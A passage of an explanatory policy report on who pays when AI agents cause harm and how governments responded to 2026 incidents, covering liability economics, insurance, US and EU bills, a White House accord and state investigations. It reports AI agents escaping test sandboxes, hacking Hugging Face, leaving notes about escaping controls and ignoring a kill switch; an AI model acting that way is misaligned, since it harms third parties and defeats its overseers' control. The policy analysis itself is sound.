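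A developer can also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, answers that a developer can be responsible for a known kind of failure without predicting each instance, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. He would trace responsibility through the choice of objective, training, deployment, the user's instructions and later monitoring. After July, developers can hardly claim that a breakout from a hacking test is an unknown kind of failure.

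Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Courts will soon have a chance to rule on some questions of developer liability in the case. OpenAI is contesting it and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model.

### Why a developer might decline a worthwhile precaution

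Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $10 billion to $1 billion. This $9 billion reduction is larger than the $5 billion cost, so society should want the precaution.

The developer has assets of $100 billion and can't pay more than that, whatever a court awards. Its expected liability falls from $1 billion to $0.1 billion, a saving of only $0.9 billion. If investigators can trace the agents to the developer only half the time, the saving halves to $0.45 billion. A developer that compares only costs and liability will decline.

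| Most the developer can pay | Chance of tracing the agents | Expected liability saved | Buys the $5 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 100% | $9 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $4.5 billion | No |
| $100 billion | 100% | $0.9 billion | No |
| $100 billion | 50% | $0.45 billion | No |

Even with perfect tracing, the developer would need about $556 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. With tracing at 50%, a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would still decline the precaution, so greater assets alone wouldn't make it worthwhile.

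Tracing an agent to its developer is difficult. In May 2026 an attacker flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, and the registry had to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". Agents that chose other names might have been harder to link to the company. OpenAI has said it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright.

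The example leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as reputation, regulation and the developer's own wish not to cause a disaster. It also describes the worst case. If the possible harm were $10 billion, the developer could pay all of it, and with good tracing it would have the right incentive. Liability therefore suits break-ins like those of 2026 better than the outbreak people fear most.

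### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm their models might do. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion without the precaution and perhaps little more than $1 billion with it. The developer would then buy the precaution to save about $9 billion on its premium, even though its own assets were no larger.

This calculation assumes that the insurer can pay $1 trillion and can tell whether the precaution works. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt both, based on the history of insurance against hacking. Companies didn't have to report most incidents, so insurers lacked data. Attackers also changed their methods, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many premiums.

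Insurers also struggled to judge how secure their customers were. They relied on questionnaires and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. If AI insurers did the same, the developer in the example would pay the same premium with or without the precaution, so it would again decline to take it.

The possible losses are also hard to insure because many companies depend on the same few models. One failure could produce claims everywhere at once, and an insurer couldn't balance them against unaffected customers. A law could require less cover, but in the example, $200 billion of cover would save the developer at most $1.8 billion.

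Some insurers are already withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, general liability policies renewed since January 2026 may exclude claims involving generative AI, though a division of the insurer Munich Re has launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses. Compulsory insurance might force developers and insurers to collect better data. But if no insurer offers enough cover, requiring it would effectively ban development.

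### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes another way to make developers take account of harms they could never pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it is still solvent and the courts still function.

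Suppose that the model in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a near miss with $100 million of damage, and that the same precaution cuts this to 2%. Ordinary liability for the catastrophe gives the developer $0.9 billion of the $9 billion incentive it should have, which leaves $8.1 billion missing. The award that makes up the difference is:

$8.1 billion / (0.20 − 0.02) = $45 billion

The developer can afford $45 billion, so the precaution now pays for itself. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is useful to make developers pay for near misses. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a smaller payment for each one has the same effect on the developer's expected costs.

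The award is also 450 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and the precaution would then save the developer only about $160 million more than before. The court has also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's proposal punishes risk rather than past harm to others, but a developer would certainly appeal.

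A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Experts disagree about such probabilities by factors of ten or more, and the award would vary just as much. If the July attack had gone to trial under this scheme, one expert might have called it a narrow escape and another a contained test that got out of hand. A developer facing a $45 billion award would have a strong reason to hide its near misses, which are the incidents the public most needs to hear about.

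### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It deals with hacking and applies to both developers and operators, the people or companies that run an agent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the conditions:

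- An operator is liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) likewise reports that the bill covers both groups.

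Under the conditions for developers, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. A developer's main defences would be that it had no reason to know about the agent's hacking ability or that its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could not have used the first defence in July, because it was running a test of hacking skill. It might have argued that sandboxes were a reasonable safeguard, but a prosecutor would have replied that an agent had already escaped in May.

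Hawley's own description sets a higher bar for liability. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that corporations would be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, whereas a company can fail to take reasonable precautions through carelessness. A developer that never looked for dangerous behaviour might therefore be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions but not for recklessness.

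Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. This partly addresses the problem of limited assets, because an executive can't avoid a prison sentence by letting the company go bankrupt. But it doesn't help when nobody can trace the agents. A vague offence might also drive careful people out of the job, so it matters how the law defines "reasonable safeguards".

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm that developers' agents cause. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) adds that they could claim damages. Hugging Face, which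 had no contract with OpenAI for the agents that attacked it, would be a typical third party. The press accounts do not describe the standard of fault or the defences, which will largely determine how much easier it becomes to sue.

Hawley had already sponsored a broader bill in September 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. PolicyRisk adds that a court could infer a defect from some incidents, which would help victims who can't inspect a model. The bill defines a developer as someone who makes a product for others or for their own use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. It might therefore cover an unreleased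 model, which ordinary product law probably doesn't.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants states to go further. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own. Strict liability would remove disputes about whether a developer took reasonable care. But the developer in the worked example would still decline the precaution, because the calculation was already based on it losing every case that investigators could trace to it.

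### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The day before announcing his bill with Murphy, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents. He compared AI with any other product whose maker pays when it hurts people, and predicted that liability would make companies give more attention to training.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave this approach the most support. He told senators that consumer-protection law and state tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) could already apply to AI companies, because judges can adapt old principles to new situations. But he warned that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws written for human offenders. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law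 when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to such an attack.

The other witnesses whose advice the press reported concentrated on finding problems earlier:

- Chris Painter, the president of METR, called for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. He said agents work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems.
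- Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. He also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, wanted developers to disclose incident logs and how much computing power they spend on alignment. He was also the most willing to slow development, and suggested that developers might have to put fewer resources into improving their models.

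Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos also testified, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

These proposals would make liability more effective. Incident logs help a victim prove what a developer knew. Without them, the victim may have to rely on the developer's own account. Researchers inside a company can also spot a precaution that the company skipped.

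The senators disagreed more sharply than the witnesses. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, stressed competition with China, while the Democrats Andy Kim and Richard Blumenthal wanted binding safety rules. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### Liability in the European Union

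The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

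A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. This defence could be important for AI because even a model's developers don't fully understand it. However, each known incident makes the defence harder to use. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

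Under the directive, a person can claim only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, and not for property or data used solely for work. A company can't claim for its own losses, so Hugging Face would have got nothing in July, even if the main model had been on the European market.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people and companies bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hacked European company therefore still depends on its own country's negligence rules.

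### Contracts that shift responsibility to customers

A developer can also reduce its expected liability by changing its contracts. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a clause can make sense between two companies that understand the risk. A customer deploying an agent with access to payroll knows more about that use than the developer does. The Institute for Law & AI supports giving contracts wide latitude for this reason, but makes an exception for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

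A contract normally can't stop a third party from suing the developer. But if the customer has promised to cover the developer's losses, the customer ultimately pays, and the developer has less reason to prevent the harm. Small customers are least able to protect themselves because they can't inspect the model or negotiate the terms.

Several proposals would restrict contract clauses that limit or shift developers' liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a separate title about unconscionable limits on liability. A draft bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would make unreasonable limits unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's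 liability onto others. Developers would probably raise their prices in response, but those prices would then reflect the risk.

### Three cases

#### Agents on the developer's own servers

Liability is easiest to apply in cases like the July attack, where investigators can find the developer, the developer has logs, and no customer shares the blame. OpenAI could presumably also pay for the damage. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release, according to ITWeb.

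The remaining weakness of developer liability is the law itself. Intent is missing, product law fits an unreleased model badly, and courts may refuse claims for financial losses. The AI Agent Accountability Act would fix the intent problem. It would give a developer good reason to improve its sandboxes and to tell the staff who run them about earlier escapes. Weak sandboxes and uninformed staff were among the conditions that produced the attack.

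#### A customer's deployment

Suppose a haulage company gives a hosted agent its logins and asks it to chase late payments, and the agent breaks into a client's accounting system. The haulage company could have restricted the logins, and the developer could have trained the model not to break in. If only one of them were liable, the other would have little reason to act.

Pearson (2026), writing in a law journal, would shield end users from negligence claims because AI is too complex and unpredictable for them. That is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot a question, but a business that gives an agent its passwords can understand that decision. If the underlying risk is that agents have too much authority, shielding businesses would encourage them to grant that authority.

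The AI LEAD Act would hold a deployer liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, but the haulage company did neither. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. Hawley and Murphy's bill does more to make operators careful, because it covers reckless hacking by an agent they knowingly run.

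Under joint and several liability, which the Future of Life Institute proposes, the client could recover its full damages from either company, and the two companies would then split the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). This protects the client if the haulage company goes bankrupt and gives both companies a reason to take precautions. It may also make a developer pay for the carelessness of a customer with less money, so developers would probably insist on safer permissions before selling access.

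#### Anonymous copies of an open model

Developer liability is weakest when somebody downloads a model, trains away its refusals, and tells it to spread. Palisade did the same in its research, but without the retraining. Investigators may never find the person responsible. They may recognise the model and find its developer, but the developer will argue that somebody else changed and launched it.

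The Future of Life Institute's product bill would keep the developer responsible unless a third party altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Developers know that people remove refusals from open models, so a court might well find that change foreseeable. The AI LEAD Act limits strict liability when a deployer makes a major unauthorised change, but it is unclear whether a change counts as unauthorised if the model's licence allows it.

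A victim who won a large judgment in an American court against a Chinese developer such as Alibaba would have trouble collecting more than the developer's assets in the United States. Even a successful lawsuit would not recall weights that had already been published. Liability helps only if the developer expects it before publication, and then it mainly affects whether the developer publishes at all.

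### Delay, innovation and open-source developers

Lawsuits can take years. In the population model's example, the growth rate doubles every six months, so it would rise 64-fold during a three-year case. The prospect of paying damages changes behaviour immediately when developers know roughly what they will owe, but uncertainty about the law will weaken this incentive until judges have decided some cases. The DT Next editorial concludes that victims should start suing now, citing lawsuits that forced makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business.

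In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) finds that plaintiffs have had little success in court against technology companies, and proposes professional licences for the engineers who build commercial AI. Licensed engineers could refuse to cut corners before any harm occurred, but their employers could still overrule them unless the licence gave them real power.

Liability may also make companies more secretive. Schwarcz and Wolff report that companies with insurance against hacking bring in lawyers early, partly to keep information out of later lawsuits. OpenAI let METR investigate the July attack, but its lawyers might advise against allowing another investigation if the findings could cost the company billions. A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem because failing to report would be an offence.

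Liability could also slow useful work. A federal policy framework described in The Fulcrum warns against open-ended liability and against holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Economists also argue that the developer of any new technology may withhold a product that society would want if it must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. This is a good reason not to impose strict liability for every bad chatbot answer, but a weaker objection to strict liability for catastrophes, because a developer with limited assets would pay for only part of the harm anyway.

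Open-source developers have a stronger complaint, because they can't monitor or switch off copies of their models and often earn nothing from them. A volunteer who risks ruin over a stranger's misuse will stop publishing. Lawmakers can avoid this by limiting the strictest rules to a few companies. The model legislation on catastrophic harm from Future of Life Institute (2026) would not cover university researchers or start-ups, among others. The European exemption depends on whether the activity is commercial. Both approaches make more sense than exempting all open models, because some come from large companies such as Alibaba, which can afford to test a model for self-replication before publishing it.

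## What governments reached for after the 2026 incidents

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills described so far, but governments had adopted several other measures since July. Those five months are a test of the common claim that a crisis leads governments to favor symptom-level measures.

### Why a crisis might favour symptoms

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden disasters that make the public and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups then often try to widen or narrow the debate. The added attention doesn't necessarily lead anyone to learn what went wrong.

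Officials have to be seen to "do something" while people are watching. Everyone can see a shutdown order or a signing ceremony, but nobody sees the outbreak that a better training method prevented. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, describes five common responses to disasters. In only one does a careful investigation lead to reforms that match its findings, as when NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In the other four, officials:

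- change the law without studying the event, as with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks;
- publish a report that mainly protects themselves;
- adopt reforms that have little to do with what the investigators recommend;
- investigate thoroughly and then change nothing.

Weak groups are also easier to regulate than strong ones. After September 11, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into it. Birkland points out in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emergency response to the attacks had gone reasonably well. The FBI and the CIA, which had far more influence over whether an attack could be prevented, stayed out of the new department. FEMA was politically weaker and couldn't resist the move. The AI equivalent would be licensing hobbyists while leaving the laboratories alone.

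Finally, agencies tend to use the powers they already have, because a prosecutor can issue a subpoena within weeks while a new law can take years. But legislators wrote those powers for other problems, such as consumer fraud or chip exports, so the powers may not address the cause of this one.

Birkland adds that people use disasters to promote what they already wanted. Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of frontier models before OpenAI disclosed the July breach, and afterwards said the breach was why such testing was needed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident*. His proposal may still be a good one.

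### The responses from July to December

The table lists the main responses in the United States, the EU, the UK and China. It leaves out measures adopted before the breach and bills that their sponsors had only announced. The links in the chain of causes are training (1), a tendency or instruction to overstep (2), getting out (3), obtaining resources (4), persisting or multiplying (5) and doing harm (6). The entries for 9 October, the EU, Italy, the UK and China come from one secondary account, by the Ukrainian outlet inshe.tv, and are less certain than the others.

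| Date (2026) | Response | Status | Link | Would it have applied to the July breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | US: AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders | Proposed | 5, 6 | Uncertain, because it excludes tests |
| 23 July | US: FRONTIER Act, incident reports, audits and emergency orders | Proposed | 1–3 | Perhaps, through a report in May |
| From August | US states: investigations of OpenAI | Under way | 1–3, through incentives | They concern the breach itself |
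| September | US: Stop Rogue AI Act, standards for controlling agents | Proposed | 4, 5 | Only if OpenAI had chosen to follow them |
| 23 September | US: Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a ban and a training pause | Proposed | 1 | Yes |
| 29 September | US: White House accord | Signed, voluntary | 2, 3 | Yes, but without penalties |
| 30 September | US: FTC investigation of AI laboratories (date confirmed) | Under way | 1–3, through incentives | It covers OpenAI |
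| 1 October | US: AI Agent Accountability Act, liability for hacking by agents | Proposed | 1–3, through incentives | Probably |
| By early October | California: order for research into a "kill switch" | Adopted | 5 | No |
| By early October | Florida: request for a court order restricting OpenAI's frontier work | Requested | 1 | Yes, if a court had granted it earlier |
| 7 October | US: CLAIM Act, easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft | 1–3, through incentives | Probably |
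| 9 October | US: demand that companies report model failures immediately | Adopted | 2, 3 | Perhaps, from May |
| 14 October | EU: first checks under the AI Act | Under way | 2, 3 | Unclear, because the main model was unreleased |
| October | California: laws on validating AI auditors | Adopted | 2, 3 | Not by themselves |
| Autumn | Italy: prison terms for failing to ensure safety and human oversight | Adopted | 1–3, through incentives | Doubtful |
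| Autumn | UK: identity and limits for agents in finance | Planned | 3, 4 | No |
| Autumn | China: limits on exporting 23 AI technologies, including agents | Announced | 3 | No |
| 10 November | US: American AI Security Act, review before release | Proposed | 3 | No, because the main model was unreleased |
| 19 November | US: remote-access rule for advanced chips | In force | 1, for Chinese and other restricted companies | No |

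Of the 19 responses, nine are proposals (including Florida's request to a court), three are investigations or checks, and seven are measures governments have adopted or announced.

The claim fails in its simplest form, because only the Kill Switch Act and California's research order are limited to the last two links. Lawmakers didn't single out a weak group either, since none of these bills would license hobbyists and most target developers. OpenAI had publicly admitted that the agents were its own, so it was hard to blame anyone else.

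Proposals acted further up the chain than adopted measures. Five of the nine proposals act on training, either directly or by making developers pay for harm, compared with two of the seven adopted measures. Those two are Italy's new offence and the American chip rule, and neither targets what American laboratories do in their own tests. The gap remains if liability is counted as acting only on the third link, though the figures fall to three of nine and one of seven.

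The adopted measures that do concern those tests are mostly weak. The accord is voluntary, and California's laws deal with auditors. Nothing governments adopted in these months would clearly have required OpenAI to act differently in July. The main weakness of the response was therefore its lack of binding force, more than a preference for treating symptoms.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the crisis. Any member of Congress can introduce an ambitious bill, and most bills never pass, so proposals probably go further than adopted measures in quiet years too. Five months is also a short time to pass a law, and some of these bills may still pass.

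A bigger limitation is that the agents could be switched off. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that one later agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", but OpenAI managed to stop that training run. No copies were known to be spreading in the wild, so a takedown campaign would have had no targets. Governments might respond quite differently to an outbreak that kept doing damage for weeks, but there is no evidence on that from 2026.

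Outside the United States, governments relied largely on existing powers. The EU's AI Office began its checks because agents had escaped control, only months after the EU postponed some of the AI Act's requirements to 2027 and 2028. The British rules cover only the sector that the regulator already supervises. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, likewise adopted 12 rules for agents in finance that require a person to approve risky operations.

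### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
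- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This fits the July breach better than several of the bills do. The first promise covers training, so it applies even though the main model was unreleased. The second might have helped most, because a team responsible for checking OpenAI's controls would have had good reason to follow up on the agent that reached the internet in May.

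But no one can enforce the accord. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Even meeting to do that carries a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and in February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which shows how easily a company can change such a commitment.

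The largest companies also had unusual access while the government was deciding what to do. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting about regulating frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The advantage of strong groups is clearest here. The companies couldn't avoid blame for the incidents, but the terms they signed up to carry no penalties.

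On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a quick and visible measure. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Their report is due around the start of February 2027, four months after the accord and too late to inform it.

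In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), Birkland uses the term "fantasy documents" for papers that officials produce mainly to prove they have done something. It would be unfair to call the accord one yet, because METR and OpenAI had published their findings about July a month earlier and its four promises address real failures in that case. The label would fit if the auditors turned out to have little access, or if boards ignored the auditors' findings.

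### State audit laws

Illinois had acted on safety audits before the breach, so its law isn't in the table. The law shows that measures acting on the second and third links don't require a crisis.

California's October laws create a process for validating AI auditors. This matters because the White House accord leaves companies free to choose their own auditors, and they may choose lenient ones. But the validation process doesn't by itself require anyone to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom's separate order calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

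Audits also have to happen at the right time. The July tests started only six weeks after the escape to the internet on 26 May, so an annual audit on a random date would have had about a 12% chance of falling in between. An earlier audit could still have found the poor communication between OpenAI's teams.

### Investigations

Prosecutors acted faster than legislators. By 4 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes an agent left itself about escaping its controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. On 24 August one of them, Steve Marshall of Alabama, subpoenaed the company's safety protocols and records of its models' behaviour. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is investigating whether OpenAI broke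 the state's consumer protection laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of the month. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 9 October, inshe.tv reports.

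Consumer protection law fits this case poorly because the main victim in July was another company. The investigations may still be valuable, because a prosecutor, unlike METR, can demand the records behind OpenAI's account of its own training. If those records show why training reinforced the probing of off-limits systems, legislators will be better able to write a rule that addresses that cause.

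Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went furthest, asking a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing to work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware. If granted, the injunction would restrict frontier development at one company without any new law. Officials can therefore sometimes use existing powers to address more than symptoms. Bonta and other attorneys general of both parties evidently don't think these powers are enough, since they wrote to Congress in September asking it to regulate large AI models.

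### The chip rule and China

The chip rule of 19 November is the only new binding federal regulation in the table. National Law Review explains that the export-control bureau, BIS, wrote it with China in mind. Besides restricting rentals, the rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted to restricted users. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS used the same document to repeal the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights. BIS had never enforced the older rule, so the repeal changes little in practice, though a government worried about copies in the wild would have had a reason to keep a control on the third link.

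The rule also followed a scandal of its own. In late October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, and BIS released the rule four days later, as Lau and colleagues recount. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.)

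BIS is very unlikely to have drafted the 132-page rule in four days. But it described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. The scandal may have settled that disagreement, although this is speculation. If so, the scandal, rather than the July crisis, led to a binding rule in 2026.

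### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many were probably thinking about electricity, water and land as well as rogue agents, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

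The new majority can investigate and decide which agency work to fund, such as more technical staff at NIST, the standards agency. But it can't easily pass laws, because in the Senate it is four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains that the president also keeps every AI policy he has set up without Congress, including voluntary reviews of frontier models before release.

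The elections could also affect the state investigations. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Texas, both members of the 15-state coalition led by Iowa's Republican incumbent, Brenna Bird. The new attorneys general will decide whether to continue the investigations, and the joint letter to Congress suggests that the issue has support in both parties.

The law firm Jones Walker expects agent security to be perhaps the easiest AI issue for a divided Congress to legislate on, and cites the Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on familiar cybersecurity methods. House leaders of both parties also support adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill, and one proposed text would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If both efforts succeed, the first new federal laws after the incidents will limit China's access to chips and help organisations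 control agents on their networks. Binding limits on what American laboratories train would still need the president's signature.

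## Preparing measures before the crisis

Several bills were before Congress within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, yet none had become law by December. The political scientist John Kingdon's model of policy change helps explain why a shock wasn't enough. It has three "streams", which develop largely independently of one another:

- The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as needing action.
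- The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have already worked out and that look feasible and affordable.
- The politics stream consists of the public mood, the interest groups and the people in office.

Major change becomes possible when all three come together, usually for a short time. Kingdon calls this period a policy window, and the crisis window after an outbreak is one example. Even then, somebody has to connect a proposal to the problem and get it adopted.

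An outbreak supplies only the problem stream. It may also shift the public mood, which is part of the politics stream, but it doesn't change who holds a majority in the Senate or who can veto a bill. If nobody has worked out a proposal beforehand, officials have to write one while the policy window is closing.

Root-cause measures suffer most from a lack of preparation. A shutdown order requires legal authority and a company to receive it. A limit on frontier training requires a threshold, a way to verify compliance, an agency with technical staff and a way to deal with foreign competition. If these aren't ready before the crisis, containment becomes the default response.

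The population model gives a rough estimate of how delay weakens a law. In the earlier example, growth doubles every six months and overtakes removal after 8.5 months. A law that lengthens the doubling time to twelve months moves that point to month 17 if it takes effect at once, to month 14 if it takes effect after three months, and to month 11 if it takes effect after six. Each month spent drafting the law therefore makes growth overtake removal one month sooner.

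### What earlier disasters led to

Past crises suggest that a shock leads to an international agreement more readily when a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests are compatible, and a solution is available. The last row of the table is a judgement of how these conditions apply to July 2026.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Compatible interests | Solution | International result |
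|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Little interest in a treaty | Domestic reforms | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty in 2025, with weak enforcement |
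| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No | Yes, within a week | Little | Partly | Drafts only | At most, a US–China dialogue |

After Chernobyl, governments could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts, treaty lawyers and members from both sides of the Cold War. The accident's severity doesn't fully explain their response, since the 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

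The response to ozone depletion took longer to prepare. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme had set up a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had also developed profitable substitutes, which gave it a reason to support a ban.

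Measures adopted after a small accident can also serve as a model after a larger one. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation and led to no treaty, but American plant operators responded by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants. Operators worldwide copied the institute after Chernobyl.

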